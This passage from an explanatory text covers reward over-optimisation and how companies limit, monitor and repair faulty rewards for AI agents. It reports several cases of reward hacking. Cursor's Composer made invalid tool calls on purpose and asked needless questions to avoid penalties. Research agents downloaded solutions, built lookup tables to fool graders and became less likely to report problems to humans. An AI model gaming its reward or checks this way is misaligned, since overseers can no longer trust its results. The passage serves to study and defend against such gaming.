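Rawat tested how well such estimates choose between policies in a simulated shop where he could calculate each policy's true value. The shop offers each of 40 customers in turn one of six discounts, from nothing to 25 per cent. Customers compare the offer with the average of past discounts, so generous offers now reduce later demand. He compared six policies: full price, a fixed 5 per cent discount, a fixed 10 per cent discount, random discounts, the discount with the highest immediate margin, and a policy trained on logged data. Full price had the highest true value, 3.95,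 and the worst policy had a value of 3.61.

Rawat generated three kinds of log, each with 500 sequences of customers. In the first, the shop chose every discount at random. In the second, it used the policy of maximising immediate margin, with some random variation. The third mixed seven past policies, with one policy per sequence. He then compared three ways of estimating a policy's value: fitting a model of long-run value, reweighting as above, and combining the two. The table shows how much value the shop lost on average by choosing the policy with the highest estimate.

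| Log | Fitted model | Reweighting | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| One policy with some variation | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Seven past policies | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Picking one of the six candidates at random would lose 0.20 on average, so with the first two logs, none of the methods was clearly better than picking at random, and some were worse.

With the log of random discounts, the fitted model undervalued the best policy by 0.23, which is surprising because that log contains every discount many times. However, the log lacks customers who have become used to paying full price. When the shop picks discounts at random, the average past discount stays well above zero. Under the full-price policy it falls to zero, and in 75 per cent of the situations that this policy leads to, it is lower than almost any value in the log. The model therefore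 had to extrapolate to predict how those customers would behave.

The mixed log worked better because some past policies had offered few discounts for long enough to change customers' expectations. So a company should keep logs from several old policies, including the probability of each logged action. But Rawat's mixture was unusually helpful because four of the six candidates closely resembled policies in it. The candidate trained on logged data resembled none of those policies, and its effective sample size for reweighting was only 1.5 sequences out of 500.

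### Limited live trials

In a live trial, a small, randomly chosen group of customers gets the new agent and the rest keep the old system. The trial measures customers' real reactions, which a simulator can only assume and the log only partly covers. But if the agent harms one customer in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 500 customers has a 61 per cent chance of harming none of them. A one-week trial would also be too short to show that the shop's discounts reduce full-price sales a month later.

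Some companies cannot split their customers at random. Rawat notes that Tmall could not legally charge different customers different prices for the same product at the same time, so it compared similar products instead. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, switches between its old and new systems by time slot, because two systems running in the same city would compete for the same drivers. These comparisons need more care because products and time slots differ in other ways.

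Rawat recommends fixing the evaluation plan before development begins and keeping the current system available as a fallback. The plan should include the level of complaints or lost customers at which the company will stop the trial. Otherwise, a manager who sees sales rising may find reasons to ignore these problems.

### Where the true score peaks

If the tests show that a reward is useful only up to a point, the designer needs a way to limit optimisation. Most methods limit how far the agent's policy, π, can move from a reference policy, π_ref. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the choices the agent makes. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the agent favours choices that the reference policy seldom makes.

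In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true score changes with this distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" model to define the true score. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate its judgements from up to 90,000 comparisons, then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

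The simplest method they studied was *best-of-n selection*, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score closely followed

d(α − βd)

Here α represents how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping slightly early sacrifices little of the gain. The gain is already 2.4 at d = 4, and about 1.9 at d = 2.5, half the best distance.

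These round numbers are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested up to 60,000 answers per question (a d of about 3.2), and the curve they had fitted using at most 1,000 still predicted the results well.

For reinforcement learning, the formula that best fit the results was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their errors grew more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same divergence, although only two sizes were tested.

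"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a penalty for KL divergence from the initial model during reinforcement learning. The penalty worked much like stopping early. The trained model ended up closer to the initial one, but its true score was no better than that of an unpenalised model at the same distance. The paper warns that this finding may depend on the settings used. Its method also cannot detect errors in human judgement, because it treats the score from the gold model, which stands in for human judges, as correct by definition.

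Later work has extended these curves to other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from people's preferences, so the curve still peaks without a separate proxy model. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, since a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

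Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data affects the best distance. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further away brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Since the limit depends on a logarithm, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million only doubles the divergence worth using.

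They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak score, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M explained only 57 per cent. The results are therefore better evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the square root. A model again supplied the comparisons, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy.

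### The geometry of going too far

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically why training on a proxy often raises the true reward and then lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. The long-run reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function increases fastest in one fixed direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, even if that lowers the true reward.

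Suppose the shop's agent can send an offer, send a delivery update or stay silent. The proxy gives 2 for an offer, 1 for an update and 0 for silence. The true values are 1, 2 and 0.

| Stage | Offers | Updates | Silence | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No silence left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Only offers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

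The agent first replaces silence with offers, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once there is no silence left, it can raise the proxy only by replacing updates with offers, which lowers the true reward.

The proxy gives a warning at the turn. Both stages move the policy the same distance, but the proxy gains 0.67 in the first and only 0.33 in the second. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The designer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, where an angle of zero means that the two rank all policies identically. Training should stop when

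proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × the steepest possible gain

In the example, the rate of gain halves at the turn. Since sin(30°) is one half, the designer should stop there if the angle could be more than 30 degrees. The angle is actually 60 degrees, so stopping is right.

The rule protects against the worst case, so it can stop an agent that should have continued. Suppose an offer is really worth 2 and an update is worth nothing. This true reward is only 30 degrees from the proxy, but a designer who had allowed for 60 degrees would still stop at the turn. The shop would then earn 1.33 instead of 2.

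Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated rewards in small simulated worlds, where they could calculate every policy's true value. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ. Calculating the distances exactly is impractical for a large system, but a company could estimate θ by having experts score a sample of outcomes.

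### Penalising departures from the reference policy

With a penalty, the engineer doesn't have to choose a stopping point in advance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective for language models:

maximise average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each action by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

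A strong penalty therefore also preserves the reference policy's bad behaviour. Suppose the shop's old system sends 90 per cent of its messages, and a corrected reward makes sending a message worth 1 less than dropping it. With τ = 1, the new agent still sends 77 per cent of its messages. With τ = 0.2, it sends 6 per cent, but the weaker penalty gives less protection against any faults left in the reward.

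*Correlated Proxies* uses its definition of reward hacking to derive a different penalty. In that definition, the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the reference policy. This correlation doesn't measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward in situations that the reference policy avoids, so the penalty should be heaviest where the new agent does things that the reference policy rarely did.

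KL divergence is not very sensitive to such changes. Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which squares each new frequency, divides it by the corresponding old one, adds up the results and subtracts 1. The table compares the two measures for a single choice.

| Change in how often the agent takes an action | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |

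The second change is smaller than the first when measured by KL divergence, but more than five times as large when measured by χ² divergence. The χ² value is so much larger because the old system rarely took the action, which also means there is little evidence about the action's effects.

They also compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as what they do in it. One unusual action, such as unsubscribing a customer from order updates, may barely change the agent's average choices but affect everything that happens to her afterwards. The full penalty is

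σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The less the proxy correlates with the true reward, the heavier the penalty. In practice, a second network estimates the χ² divergence by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language-model training. In all four, comparing the situations that policies reached gave a better true reward than comparing actions alone. In some, the researchers found hardly any action-based penalty that both prevented reward hacking and allowed a worthwhile improvement. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the weight of the penalty than the KL version, and often achieved a higher reward.

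Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the smallest improvement that a policy could bring, given the correlation:

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and the gains in both rewards are measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.6, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy. If the agent can achieve the same gain with χ² = 1.25, the worst case is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and some improvement is certain. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained agents to maximise this worst case, and in five simulated environments these agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the earlier penalty.

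The certainty depends on knowing r, which means measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the old system's behaviour. It also holds only if the new agent stays within situations that the old one sometimes reached. Outside them, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Suppose the reference policy gives a useless answer once in a million times, and a bug makes the proxy score that answer 1,000,000. All other answers score 0. If the agent learns to give the useless answer 1 per cent of the time, its average reward rises to 10,000, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08. A penalty weight of 1, or even 1,000, would make no practical difference. The agent's true performance is no better than before, and the company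 might wrongly conclude from the small divergence that the agent's behaviour has hardly changed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the proxy's error is *light-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, loosening the KL penalty can raise true performance without limit. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are less rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while performing no better than the reference policy. The KL penalty fails to prevent this because the penalty for making an answer more common grows only with the logarithm of the answer's original rarity, so a large enough error can always outweigh it.

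The χ² penalty does better in the example. The bug gives the proxy a standard deviation of about 1,000 under the reference policy, and √χ² is about 10. If the proxy has almost no correlation with the true reward, the penalty comes to about 10,000 and cancels the gain. But the engineer would have to know about the bug to set the right weight, because anyone who estimated the standard deviation from 10,000 logged answers would probably see only zeros.

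Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models for language models and found errors that looked light-tailed. They caution that many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, and that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors. Click counts inflated by automated accounts are a likely example. When a reward has heavy-tailed errors, capping each score may help more than strengthening the KL penalty.

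### Choosing among the better actions

Designers can also limit optimisation by using an agent that doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. A *quantiliser*, an idea that *Correlated Proxies* credits to Taylor (2016), ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the reference policy's relative probabilities within that group. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the top tenth.

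This makes an action in the top tenth at most ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and rules out all others. In the example with the bug, the probability of the useless answer rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, however high its proxy score. An agent that always chose the highest-scoring answer would give it whenever it was available. If the reference policy causes an average of 5 euros of harm per decision, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes at most 50 euros on average. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

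Choosing at random from the top fraction q of options raises the proxy score less than taking the best option. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, choosing from the top tenth raises the average score by about 1.75 standard deviations, while taking the best of 1,000 options raises it by about 3.2. A smaller q raises the score more but loosens the limit on harm.

The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. If the agent chooses from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. To keep the original limit, the designer has to rank whole plans, such as a month's messages to one customer, and choose from the best tenth. Generating and scoring enough plans may be impractical.

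Like the penalties, a quantiliser is only as sound as its reference policy. If the shop's old system pesters half its customers, a limit of ten times the old harm allows the agent to pester all of them. If the old system never sends a better kind of message, the quantiliser won't either. A company that doubts its old system should improve it by hand, or collect examples of good decisions from experienced staff, before using it as a reference.

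## Monitoring a live agent and repairing its reward

Tests before launch cover only the customers, products and policies a company has at the time. All of these change later, and so does an agent that keeps learning. The company therefore has to keep measuring what the agent does, and should decide before launch how it will respond if the measurements get worse.

### Guardrails, alarms and rollback

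*Guardrail metrics* are measures that the designer keeps out of the reward and watches for harm. The designer can pick them from the items that the reward omits in the list of gains and losses drawn up earlier. Suppose the shop launches its discount agent with margin as the only reward. The levels in the table are invented.

| Left out of the reward | Guardrail metric | Investigate at | Roll back at |
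|---|---|---|---|
| Later full-price sales | Full-price sales over four weeks, compared with a holdout group | 2% lower | 5% lower |
| Customers' annoyance | Complaints about prices per 1,000 orders | 3 | 6 |
| Orders split to collect several discounts | Customers placing three or more orders in a day | 1% | 3% |

Unrewarded behaviour can decline even when nothing in the reward opposes it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents by rewarding the results of their joint work. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report a problem to a human. The researchers suspect this happened because reporting earned no reward, but they did not test this. Anyone who tracked only refusals would have missed the change.

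The table has two alarm levels because false alarms add up. If a company watches ten unrelated metrics, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm with every new version, about 10 per cent of versions will set off at least one false alarm. If the company releases five versions a day, that would happen about every two days, and its staff would soon stop taking rollbacks seriously.

Some alarms need a fixed threshold and others need a baseline. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor sets alarms for the tools its coding agents use, such as file search. An error of unknown type always means a bug, so an alarm goes off when the rate of these errors for any tool passes a fixed threshold. A search may time out only because the user's codebase is enormous, so the alarm for errors of that kind goes off when their rate rises well above its usual level,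 which Cursor calculates separately for each tool and each model.

A baseline that moves with every version can hide a slow decline. Suppose each new version makes 1 per cent fewer edits than the last, and the alarm goes off only when edits fall by 5 per cent from one version to the next. After 33 versions, or about a week at one version every five hours, the agent makes 28 per cent fewer edits and the alarm has never gone off. The company should also compare each version with one that it keeps unchanged for months.

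Heule and Katz describe alarms but no rollback rule. A useful rule would specify which version to restore and who on duty can restore it without asking permission. It should also require any training in progress to stop, because if the reward is at fault, an agent that keeps learning from it will pick up the same behaviour again.

The company should monitor the agent's mix of actions as well as the outcomes, because the mix often changes first. A fall in full-price sales takes weeks to appear, but the shop can see within a day that the agent has gone from offering discounts to half its shoppers to nine in ten. There may be a good reason for the change, such as a rival's sale, so someone should read a sample of the agent's decisions before anyone orders a rollback.

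### Composer: a new version every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, explains how Cursor trains the agent on the reactions of real users, a method it had already used for its Tab feature. Companies usually train coding agents in simulated programming environments, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer, which is fairly easy.

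In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model and tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the data come from the version it is training, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

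Cursor reports that in live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The reward also comes from users' reactions, so the first two measures may overlap with what Cursor trained the model to improve. In that case, they are good evidence that the training worked but weaker evidence that the code got better, since an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for years.

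Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, writes that Cursor tracks several signs of a good result and checks whether they move together. Live tests also reveal some versions of the agent whose code satisfies an automatic grader but which programmers find worse to use.

### Avoiding a bad score by not trying

Composer found two ways to escape penalties, and both follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it. These figures are invented, since Cursor has not published its own. If p is the chance of success, the expected reward for trying is

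p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An agent that attempts a task with a 30 per cent chance of success scores −0.4 on average. Any action that scores 0 is better, so the agent gains by avoiding every task with less than an even chance of success.

The user would usually want the agent to try. Suppose a good edit is worth 1 to her, a bad one is worth −0.2 because she can undo it, and a needless question is worth −0.1. With a 30 per cent chance of success, trying the hard task is worth 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16, which is better than asking. She would want the agent to try whenever its chance of success was above about 8 per cent, but the reward favours asking until that chance reaches 50 per cent.

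Composer's first exploit involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it.

The agent could learn to make broken calls even though its trainers threw those examples away, because it still learned from the penalised attempts that remained. Each penalised attempt makes attempts on similar tasks less likely, and since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, the alternatives, including a broken call, become more likely. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1 in the calculation, trying, at −0.4, is again the better option.

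The general mistake is to drop failures that the agent can cause. Zarov and colleagues rejected one design for their grading system because it would have stopped grading with an error whenever a security barrier failed. An agent could then have avoided every bad grade by disabling the barrier.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so each question could look reasonable by itself, but the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the share.

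In the calculation above, the agent would still edit whenever an edit was more likely to be good than bad, so its editing rate would fall and then level off. Jackson and colleagues say the incentive never reversed for their agent because of a quirk in the reward, which they do not describe. A reward that penalised bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have this effect, since any edit with some risk would score below a question.

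They do not describe the repair in detail either. One option is to subtract a penalty for each question, say 0.6, and add the score for the edit that follows. If the agent asks a needless question and stops, it scores −0.6, which is worse than the −0.4 it would average by trying the edit without asking. If the user's answer raises the chance of success from 30 to 90 per cent, asking and then editing averages 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so asking a useful question is still better than not asking. But with this penalty the agent asks only if the answer will raise its chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, so it would skip some questions that users would welcome.

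### Do real users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward may contain a fault. However, they argue that the model is less likely to get away with it. Cheating in a simulator just earns a higher score, but people with work to do will object, and their objections help designers find the fault.

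Cursor's later experience partly supports this. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which an agent first deleted a feature from a codebase and the model then had to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. That trick earns a reward in the simulator but doesn't help a programmer who asks for a new feature, because no such file exists. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

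The two Composer failures are evidence on the other side, because both arose during training on real users. Users' objections can correct an agent only if they lower its reward. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. People who received needless questions may have been annoyed too, but the reward still favoured asking. Engineers found that problem by watching the editing rate.

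Users also complain only about faults they notice. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for many bugs to appear. Programmers who give up on it stop giving feedback, so the remaining users look more satisfied than the original group. Sometimes users like the fault, as many did with the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to roll back.

Jackson and colleagues add, correctly, that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, but this assumes that the reward has no faults. A better test would introduce the same fault into simulated and live training and measure how long the resulting behaviour lasted in each. Cursor has reported no such comparison, so its claim is most plausible for failures that users notice quickly and the system records as failures.

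The feedback will also change as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor expects users to return only every few hours to judge finished work. Their judgements should be clearer, but there will be fewer of them, so alarms based on them will take longer to detect a problem.

### Finding the fault

After an alarm, the engineer can take a few cases of the unwanted behaviour and compare the reward for what the agent did with the reward for what it should have done. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault. If it scores lower, training failed to find the better policy, as happened with the grid-world agents that kept resetting their needs, and more changes to the reward may not help. The engineer should also check which examples never reached the training data, because a calculation on the surviving records would have missed Composer's broken calls.

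Many repairs add a term to the reward to correct a particular habit. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), engineers watched the model during training and occasionally added rewards to correct what they saw. For example, it had begun to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used none of its tools except the terminal. The reward also penalises the model for leaving items unfinished on a to-do list it has made. Each new term can create its own loophole, and an agent could avoid this penalty by never writing a list.

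Penalising a whole session is a poor way to correct a single mistake, because one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls hardly changes Composer's total reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor instead inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's choice. It then trains the model to make the hinted choice without the hint. The rest of the session keeps its ordinary reward.

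### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Engineers can automate part of this work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + g

In this method, designers first train an agent on the current reward. They then pair records of its behaviour with records from a reference policy and ask people which record in each pair they prefer. A neural network learns a correction to the reward from the answers, and the designers repeat the process with the corrected reward.

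Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It keeps the correction close to zero where the original reward ranked two records as people did. Otherwise, it tends to lower the score of the record people rejected and leave the preferred record's score alone. Both tendencies weaken as evidence accumulates, in case the original reward was too low in places.

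The shop's messages show why it matters which score moves. The values are invented.

| Message | Original reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm about an order | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Personal offer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Newsletter (the old system) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent sends false alarms, and staff say they prefer the newsletter. If the correction lowers the reward for a false alarm to 0.3, the retrained agent switches to the personal offer, the best message, even though nobody has compared the offer with any other message. If the correction instead raises the reward for the newsletter to 1.0, the agent copies the old system and never tries the offer.

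The researchers tested the method on Pan and colleagues' traffic and pandemic simulators, an insulin simulator in which the faulty reward measured cost and the true one measured health, and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. After two repairs, the method beat every alternative in three of the four environments and matched the best one in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four, including methods that learned a reward from scratch and methods that penalised departures from the reference policy.

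The reference policy did not have to be good. The repaired agents outperformed it in every simulator, and the method still worked when the researchers started from a random policy. Penalties for leaving the reference policy need a good one, because they also preserve its faults. Comparing the agent with the reference policy was still important. In the tomato world, visiting a sprinkler made all the tomatoes look watered. A method that compared only the agent's own attempts kept refining its path to the sprinkler and never learned to water the rest.

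The main weakness of the evidence is that a program, rather than people, supplied the preferences. It generated them from the true reward, with some random errors. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato worlds, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. At a minute per comparison, two rounds of the pandemic task would take one person about 208 hours, and each comparison covers two whole pandemics. The researchers also ran each method only three times. In the insulin simulator, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made results worse, so training on a repaired reward still needs a stopping point.

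### How much work repair can take

Zarov and colleagues describe the maintenance behind one training run in unusual detail. Their agents worked in 147 environments, which are sets of automatically marked tasks such as writing a compiler or fixing a bug. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. It audited the agents' work every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time.

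The table shows how many repositories needed a fix for some of the main problems, and one repository can appear in several rows. The figure of 305 is not a count of cheating cases.

| Problem | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer | 60 |
| Crashes and limits ended sessions | 49 |
| Wrong marks, or tasks nobody could pass | 34 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or results went missing | 23 |
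| One constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Agents passed off another program's work as their own | 15 |
| Agents could recover the solution from files or the internet | 14 |

The ordinary faults matter because an agent learns from incorrect scores as readily as from correct ones. If ambitious solutions tend to run out of memory and receive a zero, the agent learns to attempt less ambitious ones.

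The audits looked for suspicious patterns, such as a large group of sessions with exactly the same score, before anyone read individual sessions. In one task, the agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A version that printed "error" for everything scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on that score. For each environment, the team also reconstructed the work of the three highest-scoring sessions and checked what it did. A shop could do the same each week with its agent's most profitable customers.

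After a repair, agents often found another exploit. When the team removed the solutions to some bug-fixing tasks from the files' version history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the solutions from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In the compiler task, an agent built a table of correct outputs for the public test programs. The graders already changed the names and spacing in those programs to catch such tables, but this one ignored names and spacing. It scored 1,247, while the best honest result was 289. Only changes to the programs' code itself defeated the table. After each repair, a company should therefore repeat all its earlier tests as well as the one that failed.

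Zarov and colleagues recommend testing every environment with trivial policies, such as doing nothing or always giving the same answer, to check that each scores about zero. Composer's case shows that a score of zero for doing nothing is safe only if an honest attempt scores more than zero on average.

The audit's size does not predict what an ordinary company would face, because a pricing agent has no hidden answers to steal and most companies maintain one or two rewards. The researchers also do not report how many hours the fixes took. But the faults kept appearing as the agents improved, and the team found many of them only by watching the agents, even though it had checked the environments before training.

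Programs can help choose which sessions people read. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built a detector for cheating from a coding model's internal activity on 24 labelled transcripts. They keep the detector out of training, which avoids the evasion Wong and colleagues saw when they trained a model against its monitor. Another language model supplied the labels and did not always agree with human judges, so people still need to check a sample of the sessions such a detector flags and of those it passes.

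### Why known loopholes should not stay open

A small loophole may be worth repairing even if it costs less than the repair, because evidence from language models suggests that the harm can spread. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-authors, which found that models that learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks went on to other kinds of misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which misaligned behaviour increased when models began to exploit their reward, but did not increase in training runs where they never learned to.

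These results concern models that can transfer behaviour learned on one kind of task to another. An agent that can only choose among five discounts has no other task where it could repeat a bad behaviour. But if a company uses one language model for coding, customer service and purchasing, a loophole in the coding reward may also affect how the model behaves in the other two.

### Who should own the guardrails

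If the discount team's bonuses depend on margin, the team has the same unbalanced reward as its agent. The team can raise an alarm level after a bad week, exclude the customers who complain most, or decide that a fall in full-price sales has some other cause. This can happen even when everyone is honest, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and the team has a financial reason to interpret it in the agent's favour.

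Someone whose pay does not depend on margin should define the guardrail metrics, hold the data and have the power to order a rollback. In a shop, this might be the head of customer service or of finance. The discount team can propose changes to the alarm levels, but that person should approve them in writing, and no change should apply to an alarm that has already gone off.

An independent owner is biased too, because people will blame her for harm she allows but give her no credit for sales. She therefore gains by stopping every doubtful version, much as Composer gained by not editing. She may also know too little about the product to tell a fault from a seasonal change. The company can judge her on needless rollbacks as well as missed harm, and have an engineer from the discount team explain each alarm to her.

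A committee that meets weekly cannot supervise an agent that changes every five hours, so the system should restore the old version automatically when a metric reaches the rollback level. The owner should then decide when training can start again. In a company too small to separate the roles, the founder can at least record the rollback levels before launch and ask an outsider, such as an accountant or a board member, to review the results each month.
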